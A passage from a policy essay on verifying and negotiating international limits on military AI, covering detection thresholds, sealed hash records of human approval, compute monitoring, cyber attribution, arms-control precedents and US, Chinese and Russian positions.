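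Inspection is a further problem for cyber tools because many of them depend on a flaw that the target has not noticed. A missile still works after inspectors have counted it, but if a government shows such a cyber tool to a rival's inspectors, the rival can repair the flaw and stop the tool from working.

The same model may also serve civilian and military users. Claude answers ordinary customers' questions and also helped US officers query Maven, so finding the model on a government computer would not reveal a violation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos, which are easy to recognise and have no civilian use, with biotechnology. Military AI is much more like biotechnology, where a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons and often stands in a factory full of commercial secrets.

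### How likely detection has to be

In the earlier example of two rival states, each gets 3 if both hold back, and a state that deploys alone gets 4. Suppose a cheat gets 1 once its rival detects the cheating and deploys too. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings an average of:

4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

Restraint is worth 3, so it is at least as good as cheating when p is one-third or more. If undetected cheating could win a war and is worth 10, the average value of cheating becomes 10 − 9p, and restraint matches or beats it only if p is at least seven-ninths, or about 78 per cent.

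Inspection must be much better when cheating can bring a decisive advantage, because the possible gain is larger while the possible loss is the same. A cheat who is caught gets 1 instead of 3 either way, a loss of 2, but one who succeeds gains 7 if the advantage is decisive and only 1 if it isn't.

Inspectors can also mistakenly accuse an honest state. If that happens 10 per cent of the time and the rival then deploys, restraint is worth only 2.8 on average, so detection has to be more likely.

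| Value of undetected cheating | Detection needed without false accusations | Detection needed with 10% false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 40% |
| 10 | 78% | 80% |
| 100 | 98% | 98% |

Severe penalties can make up for weaker inspection. If other states could punish a cheating state heavily enough to reduce its payoff to −4, a 50 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, even when success is worth 10. But a state that has already won the war may be impossible to punish, so detection also has to come in time.

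*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for a civilian agreement in which two countries pause work on the most advanced AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work would catch up. In Gan's example, the leading country has 12 months to respond at the start but less than six after two years. Cooperation can last about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These numbers are illustrative, and the time to respond could be far shorter for weapons because an army that already owns thousands of drones could switch them all to autonomous attack overnight.

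The war on Iran gives some reason to think that AI targeting alone is worth closer to 4 than to 10. But Daley points out that a country that expects a lasting and decisive lead has no incentive to accept monitoring.

### Declarations and observed tests

States could begin by declaring their weapons. Under European agreements on conventional forces, governments exchange photographs of each type of tank, its weight and the calibre of its gun. Altmann would extend this to remote-controlled weapons. Declarations help expose a state that shows an undeclared drone at a parade or loses one in battle. They don't cover anything the state keeps hidden or show which software a declared drone runs. An enemy can also learn from them how many weapons there are and perhaps where the army keeps them.

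Observing exercises and tests would reveal more. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive trials in its autonomous mode, and that large-scale trials would be difficult to hide. That is probably right for a swarm of hundreds of drones. But engineers can do much of the testing in simulation, or have the software record which targets it would choose while a human flies the drone, then compare its choices with the human's. An army at war can also test its software in battle. Observers of a real trial would learn the weapon's range, tactics and weaknesses, so armed forces would want to show them as little as possible.

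For rules about reliability, Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that states agree on test standards and each test their own systems. This would protect design secrets, but other states would have to trust each government to report its results truthfully.

### Sealed records of who gave the order

Altmann and Gubrud's main proposal is to check attacks afterwards instead of inspecting weapons beforehand. It would work roughly as follows:

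1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon separately records when it fired. The state keeps both recordings.
2. Software converts each recording into a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters even one bit of the recording. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code.
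3. Sealed boxes, built to a publicly known design, store the codes and the times. The station also sends its code to the weapon, as evidence that the two were in contact.
4. An international organisation collects the codes, either during inspections or over a secure link.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for the recordings of particular attacks, which it picks at random or on suspicion. It checks that they still produce the same codes and that a human command came before the shot.

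Random checks could be quite effective. If 5 per cent of an army's recorded attacks lacked a proper human command, a check of 50 recordings would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent did, the chance would be 39 per cent. That would be enough to deter cheating when it is worth 4, but deterring it when it is worth 10 would take a check of about 150 recordings.

These figures assume that the records include every attack, but a party that wanted to cheat would use weapons without a box. The codes also prove only that nobody has altered a recording since the boxes stored its code. An operator could stage an approval by pressing a button on camera after the software had chosen the target. A recording also would not prove that the operator had thought about the target. An approval after 20 seconds would pass unless the treaty set a minimum time, which the recordings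 would make easy to check.

Jamming would make false accusations more common. In Ukraine, drones often lose their radio link before they strike, so the station could not deliver its code and honest operators would look like cheats.

The codes themselves expose little, but their number and timing reveal how often an army attacks, so the army would probably insist on a delay. The recordings expose more, including the quality of its cameras and how its operators work. Altmann thinks armies could accept this after some months and says the extra equipment would cost very little because they already record remote-controlled attacks. He admits that researchers still need to study how states might cheat.

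Other evidence could help identify attacks that an army left out. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for weapons that react faster than a person could, or for swarms too large for their operators to control. Investigators can also examine wreckage. A drone with no means of receiving commands was probably autonomous, while one without a specialised AI chip probably was not. But a swarm may be following preprogrammed routes, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. A 2021 UN report said Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down" retreating soldiers in Libya. A senior Turkish official denied that anyone had used them autonomously, and the public evidence has never settled the matter.

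### Audits of procedures

Outside auditors could check whether a government had carried out its legal reviews, tests and training. Audits may also be the best way to check decision-support software, which does not fire weapons itself and leaves no wreckage to examine. But they cannot show that officers follow the procedures in battle, and an enemy who obtained a complete audit file would learn which weaknesses the testers had found.

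Even a willing organisation withholds some information, and an army would withhold far more than a company. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, examine internal data and interview staff about how fast the company's research was moving. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

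### Monitoring large computing sites

Most research on verifying AI agreements is about preventing companies and states from training very powerful general models. Its methods rely on AI chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, and sensors that measure their power use. Inspectors could compare the results with what a site's owner had declared. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually work for sites with thousands of chips, but much of the technology does not yet exist or has not been seriously tested.

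Finding undeclared sites gets harder as they get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure size in H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip:

- A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually see.
- A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket.
- A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and looks like nothing in particular.

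In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This result applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

This monitoring would miss most military uses. The models on Ukrainian drones are tiny by comparison, and Baker and colleagues accept that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Large models also need far fewer chips to run than to train. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.5 terabytes, would fit in the memory of about 20 H100s, so a cyber unit could run the published model from a small room. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that changes in training methods have made the amount of computing in the main training runs a less reliable guide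 to what a model can do.

Monitoring could still warn a government that a rival was training a much stronger model, but it would also expose a good deal about the inspected state. Daley warns that inspectors might learn how quickly that state could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Better analysis, including by AI, would let them infer even more from the same data. The inspected state would then share less, leaving its rival less certain and keener to demand access. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

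### Tracing cyber attacks

Governments cannot count cyber agents in advance, so rules on their use depend on attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. Investigators compare code, servers, working hours and mistakes with those from earlier attacks. The US and British governments took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya. A delay that long would still allow sanctions, but it would be too late to stop an agent while it was spreading.

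Attackers can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers found that they were forged. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. An AI agent that writes new code for each network would leave investigators less to compare, and it could imitate another group's style. But an attacker who uses a commercial model leaves records with the company that runs it, as the group in Anthropic's report did.

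Attribution identifies the attacker but usually doesn't show how the attacker made decisions. The victim of a forbidden autonomous attack might prove which country was responsible without knowing whether a person had approved each step. The victim could prove that only if the accused government handed over its own records.

Proving who carried out a cyberattack mostly puts the accuser's own secrets at risk. When the United States blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, many specialists found the published evidence thin. The New York Times later reported that the NSA had already been inside North Korean networks. A government in that position can seldom convince the public without exposing its source.

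### Intelligence and informants

Spies and informants can discover things that inspectors cannot, such as an order to switch off human approval. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START protected some intelligence gathering by forbidding the parties to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. But according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), secret AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips and data centres, which are its only inputs with a notable physical presence.

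Informants are more likely to come forward from a large programme than a small one. Training a leading model takes hundreds of people, but a handful of engineers could change the software on a drone. Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in 2003, and other states often have no way to check it.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspections. A state can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention and then expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments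 did not realise how large the programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. British and American experts visited four of the programme's laboratories in 1991 and concluded that the work was for weapons, although their hosts denied it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors, who check declared stocks and visit chemical plants. A party can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, though none has ever done so. By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared chemical agents, more than 72,000 tonnes.

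They were less successful with what states had not declared. Syria joined in 2013, but the convention's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. That year, Britain also accused Russia of using a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, which Russia denies. Inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stocks months earlier.

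*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies, concludes that the lack of formal verification allowed states to break the Biological Weapons Convention. That is true, but inspections might not have been enough. The British and American experts who visited Soviet laboratories in 1991 knew where to look largely because of Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who had defected. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones, since an army needs tonnes of them and they leave residues. Military software is closer to biological weapons, because a state can hide a small amount and make more from it later.

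### Should states adopt rules they cannot check?

The Soviet violation persuaded many officials that states should agree only to what they can check. States did this in 1963, after failing to agree on inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because instruments could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. It ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but both countries kept testing underground for decades.

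This approach would leave out a great deal of military AI. According to Altmann, a US national security commission called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Gubrud and Altmann note that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be simple to check, because inspectors could see the guns and bomb racks. But about 40 countries now own armed drones, and Altmann does not expect them to give the weapons up. States could still agree to keep sealed records, declare their drones and observe each other's exercises.

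Others would adopt rules without inspection because rules affect what armies regard as normal. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of the 128 arms control agreements they examined have no oversight. Some of these agreements work well. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. A ban also changes military practice, because lawyers put it into manuals, procurement officers stop ordering the weapon, and a soldier can refuse an order to use it.

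These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because blinding lasers and expanding bullets give an army little advantage. Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, are a harder test. More than 100 states have joined the 2008 ban, and Wan and colleagues think it has damaged the reputation of states that use them. But Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have both used them in their war, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025 because it feared Russia. Unverified rules also constrain some governments more than others, since a free press and independent courts make it harder to cheat in secret.

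The calculation suggests that rules against skipping tests or giving cyber agents to proxy groups could be worth having even without inspection, because few states would gain much by secretly breaking them. The case is weaker for a complete ban on autonomous weapons between well-matched enemies, because undetected cheating might decide a war and none of these methods comes close to a 78 per cent chance of catching it beforehand. Sealed records could make a rule on human control more credible, though they would not support such a ban. Altmann suggests that states could start keeping these records voluntarily before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

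## What the United States, China and Russia would accept

Sealed records would be of little use if the largest armed forces refused to keep them. The United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. China's position is less clear, because its diplomats have supported banning some of these weapons since 2018 but it abstained in December 2025 when 164 states voted for the General Assembly's resolution on them.

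### China's two categories of weapon

In a 2018 paper for the CCW's experts, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it was worried about:

- The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that exceed human expectations.

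In 2022 China used this list to propose two categories of weapons. States would ban "unacceptable" weapons, which have the listed characteristics. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

On a literal reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. A munition that searches a city for trucks would escape the ban because it attacks only trucks, even if its operators could not call it off. Few commanders would want a weapon that attacks anything and that nobody can stop, and using one would already be unlawful, so the ban would require China to give up almost nothing. A munition that attacks only radars but that nobody can recall seems to fit neither of the two categories.

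China's wider statements are more demanding but vaguer. In a position paper on military AI, China asked countries not to use the technology to seek absolute military advantage. But the Belfer Center group notes that China has not formalised principles for its own forces.

China wants the UN to play a large part in governing AI. In 2023 it backed creating an international body within the UN framework, and it later proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for a China-based conference, also recommends a system centred on the UN. The report concerns civilian AI, as do most of China's proposals.

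China probably abstained in 2025 because the resolution pointed towards rules wider than its own definition. When the First Committee voted on the next resolution in October 2026, China was not among the five opponents that Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) names. At the CCW's Review Conference a month later, China supported or was at least open to a new protocol, according to Antena 3. But Russia was already blocking the protocol, so China could appear flexible without accepting any particular text.

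### What the Chinese army is buying

China's purchases suggest that its proposed ban would rule out little. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study, examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020. Uncrewed and autonomous vehicles were the largest group, and the study estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones that they advertised as fully autonomous and capable of lethal strikes. In 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that uses a DeepSeek model and, according to the company, can provide combat support by itself.

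AI is central to the Chinese military's plans to modernise by 2035. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the military wants to make decisions faster than its adversaries. That aim is hard to reconcile with a strict rule on human control, because each extra check takes time.

None of these purchases would clearly break the ban China has proposed, because nobody has described any of the weapons as both unstoppable and indiscriminate. This reflects a weakness in the ban and is little evidence of restraint. Contracts and advertisements also do not show how Chinese units would use the weapons in a war. One reason to take China's talk of human control seriously is that the Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the army and would not want software to start a fight it had not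 approved.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have reached three understandings on AI and military risk. None is a treaty.

| Understanding | Who announced it | Written text | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, after President Biden met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Lima | Similar sentences in the two governments' accounts of the meeting | Which steps count as the decision; how far AI may shape warnings and advice |
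| September 2026: a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, after Xi's visit to Washington | Separate statements, with one page from China | What counts as an incident; who answers; what happens next |
| November 2026: humans are involved in military decisions that use AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a CNBC interview | None | What "involved" and "major" mean; how either side would check |

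The 2024 statement is the clearest of the three, because it names one decision and both governments published it.

In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the AI channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel. The announcements seem to cover mainly civilian models, so it is unclear whether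 a military unit that lost control of a cyber agent would have to use the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent stated the rule on human involvement in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

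The first version would prohibit a warship's close-in weapon unless switching it on counts as involvement. The second version would allow the weapon, and would probably also allow ten drones to attack a field without further orders. Neither would have changed much in the US campaign against Iran, where, according to the American commander, humans made the final decision on every strike.

China has not publicly confirmed Bessent's wording. Xinhua, its state news agency, reported that Xi said at the meeting that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). He was speaking about AI in general and did not single out military decisions. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", and that the White House did not answer a request for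 more detail. An American official told the Review Conference in Geneva that Trump and Xi had discussed human control that week, but the United States still hesitated to accept a binding treaty.

On the day the two governments announced the incident channel, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Four days later his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Neither contradicts the understanding on human involvement, because an army can buy any number of drones and still have a person order each operation. After Shenzhen, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not to ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

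### Why they do not go further

In September, Trump explained why a country that is ahead in AI resists limits. He said the United States led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that China wanted to stop American progress. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. In November he added that "whoever wins SI wins", meaning superintelligence. Vladimir Putin made almost the same prediction in 2017. Leaders who believe this will see any limit that slows their country down as a step towards losing.

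A country that is behind worries that an agreement will keep it behind. China already makes this argument about nuclear weapons. It has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so a cap at current numbers would leave China with about one warhead for every eight American ones. China therefore wants the other two to make large cuts first, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

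The United States and China could both refuse a freeze on AI development, for opposite reasons. China would remain a year behind if both countries obeyed it, while the United States would lose its lead if China secretly kept working. Neither government can check on the other well enough to know which would happen. A rule on how armies use AI avoids part of this problem because both countries can keep improving their models, but the army that gains more from speed would give up more.

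Distrust makes even small steps difficult. In May 2026, days after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", China and Russia jointly condemned the American Golden Dome missile defence project, the South China Morning Post reported. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips. When Bessent announced the understanding in an interview, he also blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and called them dangerous.

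American politics adds to the difficulty. Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee welcomed talks with China on keeping advanced models from armed groups and criminals, but warned that they must not become a "Trojan Horse for technological surrender". An administration that shared testing methods with China would have to explain to Congress why doing so did not help a rival.

War makes restraint harder for a government, but it does not determine the government's position on a treaty. Russia's forces already use AI-guided drones, but Russia opposed a treaty before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so peace might not change its mind. Antena 3 lists Ukraine and Iran, which have both been fighting, among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

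The three governments also disagree about who may make the rules. In September 2026 the United States told the UN Security Council that it rejected global governance of AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that some major powers wanted to preserve their superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony", CNews reports. Russia accepts UN talks on military AI only where it has a veto. The United States and China can deal with each other directly, but the CCW is the main forum where all three still negotiate on autonomous weapons.

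### When rivals have agreed before

Rival powers have accepted limits on weapons in worse times than these. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, looked for patterns in such limits. They argue that success depends first on whether states want a limit, which is more likely if the weapon seems horrible and has little military value. It also depends on whether the limit is workable, which is more likely if the line between permitted and forbidden is clear, states can detect and punish violations, and only a few countries have to take part.

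Blinding lasers met most of these conditions. In 1995 the United States was developing lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The idea of blinding soldiers for life disgusted people, and armies had other ways to stop an enemy. The CCW's parties banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them, and still allowed range-finders and other military lasers. China, Russia and the United States all joined the ban, though the United States did not do so until 2009.

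Landmines had more military value, especially for countries with long borders, so states ended up with two sets of rules. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to tighten the rules on mines. Under these rules, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A year later a large group of states banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The United States, Russia and China accepted the weaker rules but did not join the ban.

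This is a useful precedent for risk-based rules because all three powers accepted a numerical standard. But states could delay some of the requirements for up to nine years, and a mine's timer is far easier to test than software's ability to recognise a civilian.

In 2008, a majority again went outside the CCW and agreed to ban cluster munitions. Three years later, the United States, Russia, China and others supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have prohibited older cluster munitions. The protocol failed after about 50 states, many of them members of the stricter treaty, objected because they feared it would make the remaining munitions seem legitimate. Some of the worst stockpiles were therefore left free of a rule their owners had been willing to accept, although the objectors might reply that a weak protocol would have undermined the ban.

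Automated nuclear launch is the AI use that most resembles blinding lasers. It is horrifying, few leaders want to give up the launch decision, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Violations would be very hard to detect, but this matters less when states have little reason to cheat. Autonomous weapons that target people are more like landmines, because many armies may want them and many governments are appalled by them. Targeting software meets almost none of Scharre and Lamberth's conditions, because it is valuable and easy to hide, and there is no agreed limit on what it may advise.

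### Four routes

The route affects who joins and how strict the rules can be. The table lists the measures that states could plausibly adopt through each route.

| Route | Likely members | Measures it could carry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus treaty in the CCW | Most of its 128 parties, perhaps including all three powers | Ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully; a means of deactivation; limits on time and area | Any party can block or dilute it |
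| Treaty without the major powers | Many of the 76 states that favour negotiations | Ban on targeting people; ban on transfers; common tests and outside review | It does not bind the largest armies |
| Deal between the United States and China | Two states, with Russia possibly joining later | Human control of nuclear use; incident warnings; no cyber agents in nuclear command networks | It depends on two leaders and excludes most victims |
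| Parallel national limits | Any state that chooses to adopt them | Testing; minimum checks on targets; human approval for return fire | Governments can withdraw them |

The CCW's parties have until 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the Review Conference and later refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

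A consensus treaty will probably have to stay close to existing law. China could accept a ban on unstoppable, indiscriminate weapons because it proposed one. Russia might accept limits on time and area if each state could choose its own. A rule modelled on those for mines might gain consensus. It would require autonomous munitions to disarm themselves after a fixed time, with a maximum failure rate. Governments could test this without revealing how the weapons recognise targets. The rule would reduce the danger to civilians who arrived later, but not to those already there.

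States that want stricter rules could negotiate outside the CCW and adopt a treaty by majority vote. The treaty could ban weapons that target people and require independent review of the rest. Its members could also refuse to export such weapons, but the United States, Russia, Israel, China and Türkiye, all important makers of military drones, would probably not join, so buyers refused by a member would still have plenty of other sellers.

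The membership might also be smaller than the 76 suggest. Antena 3 reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye argued in Geneva for a non-binding agreement. For France and Germany, this is hard to reconcile with the 2025 statement they signed in favour of negotiations, and the same report lists European states among those open to a protocol. Perhaps some of them would accept a binding text only if the major powers did too. States near Russia have another reason to stay out, since several have just left the landmine treaty.

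The stricter route still makes sense for governments that would never build these weapons anyway and want to keep them from police and armed groups at home. To avoid repeating the mistake of 2011, governments that choose it should let a weaker CCW protocol go ahead alongside their treaty, provided the protocol states clearly that it does not permit what the treaty forbids.

A deal between the United States and China could go further on a few shared dangers, because only two governments have to agree and each can punish the other for breaking it. The best starting point is the 2024 statement. The two sides could add that AI will not send a launch order, and that at least two independent sources must confirm a warning of attack before anyone acts on it. They could also promise to keep autonomous cyber agents out of each other's nuclear command networks. Each side could detect some violations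 by finding the intruding agents in its own networks.

Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues for a modest first step, in which the United States and China tell each other how they think AI might cause nuclear escalation. Liao says that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Officials could work through such scenarios without disclosing any software, then use them to decide which incidents the new channel should cover. A useful text would also name the offices that answer and set a deadline for replies. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

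Russia could join some of this. After Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, the White House said the three countries would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, and Xi proposed a way for all three to communicate in a crisis. But the meeting produced no concrete agreement on weapons. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, said it could at best begin a longer process, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February, so a shared promise of human control would be a small addition to the few rules that remain between them.

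Parallel national limits avoid the argument over who may make rules for whom. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, replied with similar steps eight days later. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty or inspections. But this left no agreed way to check compliance when American officials later accused Russia of not completing its part.

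A government could begin with AI rules that also help its own forces: realistic tests before fielding, a maximum age for target records, a minimum time to check each target in planned strikes, and a ban on giving cyber agents to proxy groups. It could adopt most of these regardless of what its rivals did. Rules that slow an army down in combat, such as human approval for return fire, are harder to adopt alone, so a government might announce that it will adopt them if a rival does the same.

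The United States could work from the Coons and Reed bill and from two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress has passed neither of Kelly's bills. China could put its own promises of human control into military regulations and publish a summary. Outsiders could not confirm that Chinese units obeyed the regulations, but they could compare the summary with China's exercises and purchases.

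These two routes look the most promising for the next two years, because neither requires Trump to accept UN rules or China to admit inspectors. They would cover most of the practical duties and the most urgent nuclear ones. They would do much less for people threatened by Russian weapons, since Russia has promised very little and shown no interest in matching others' restraint. Russia's neighbours will probably rely on jamming and air defence regardless of any agreement.
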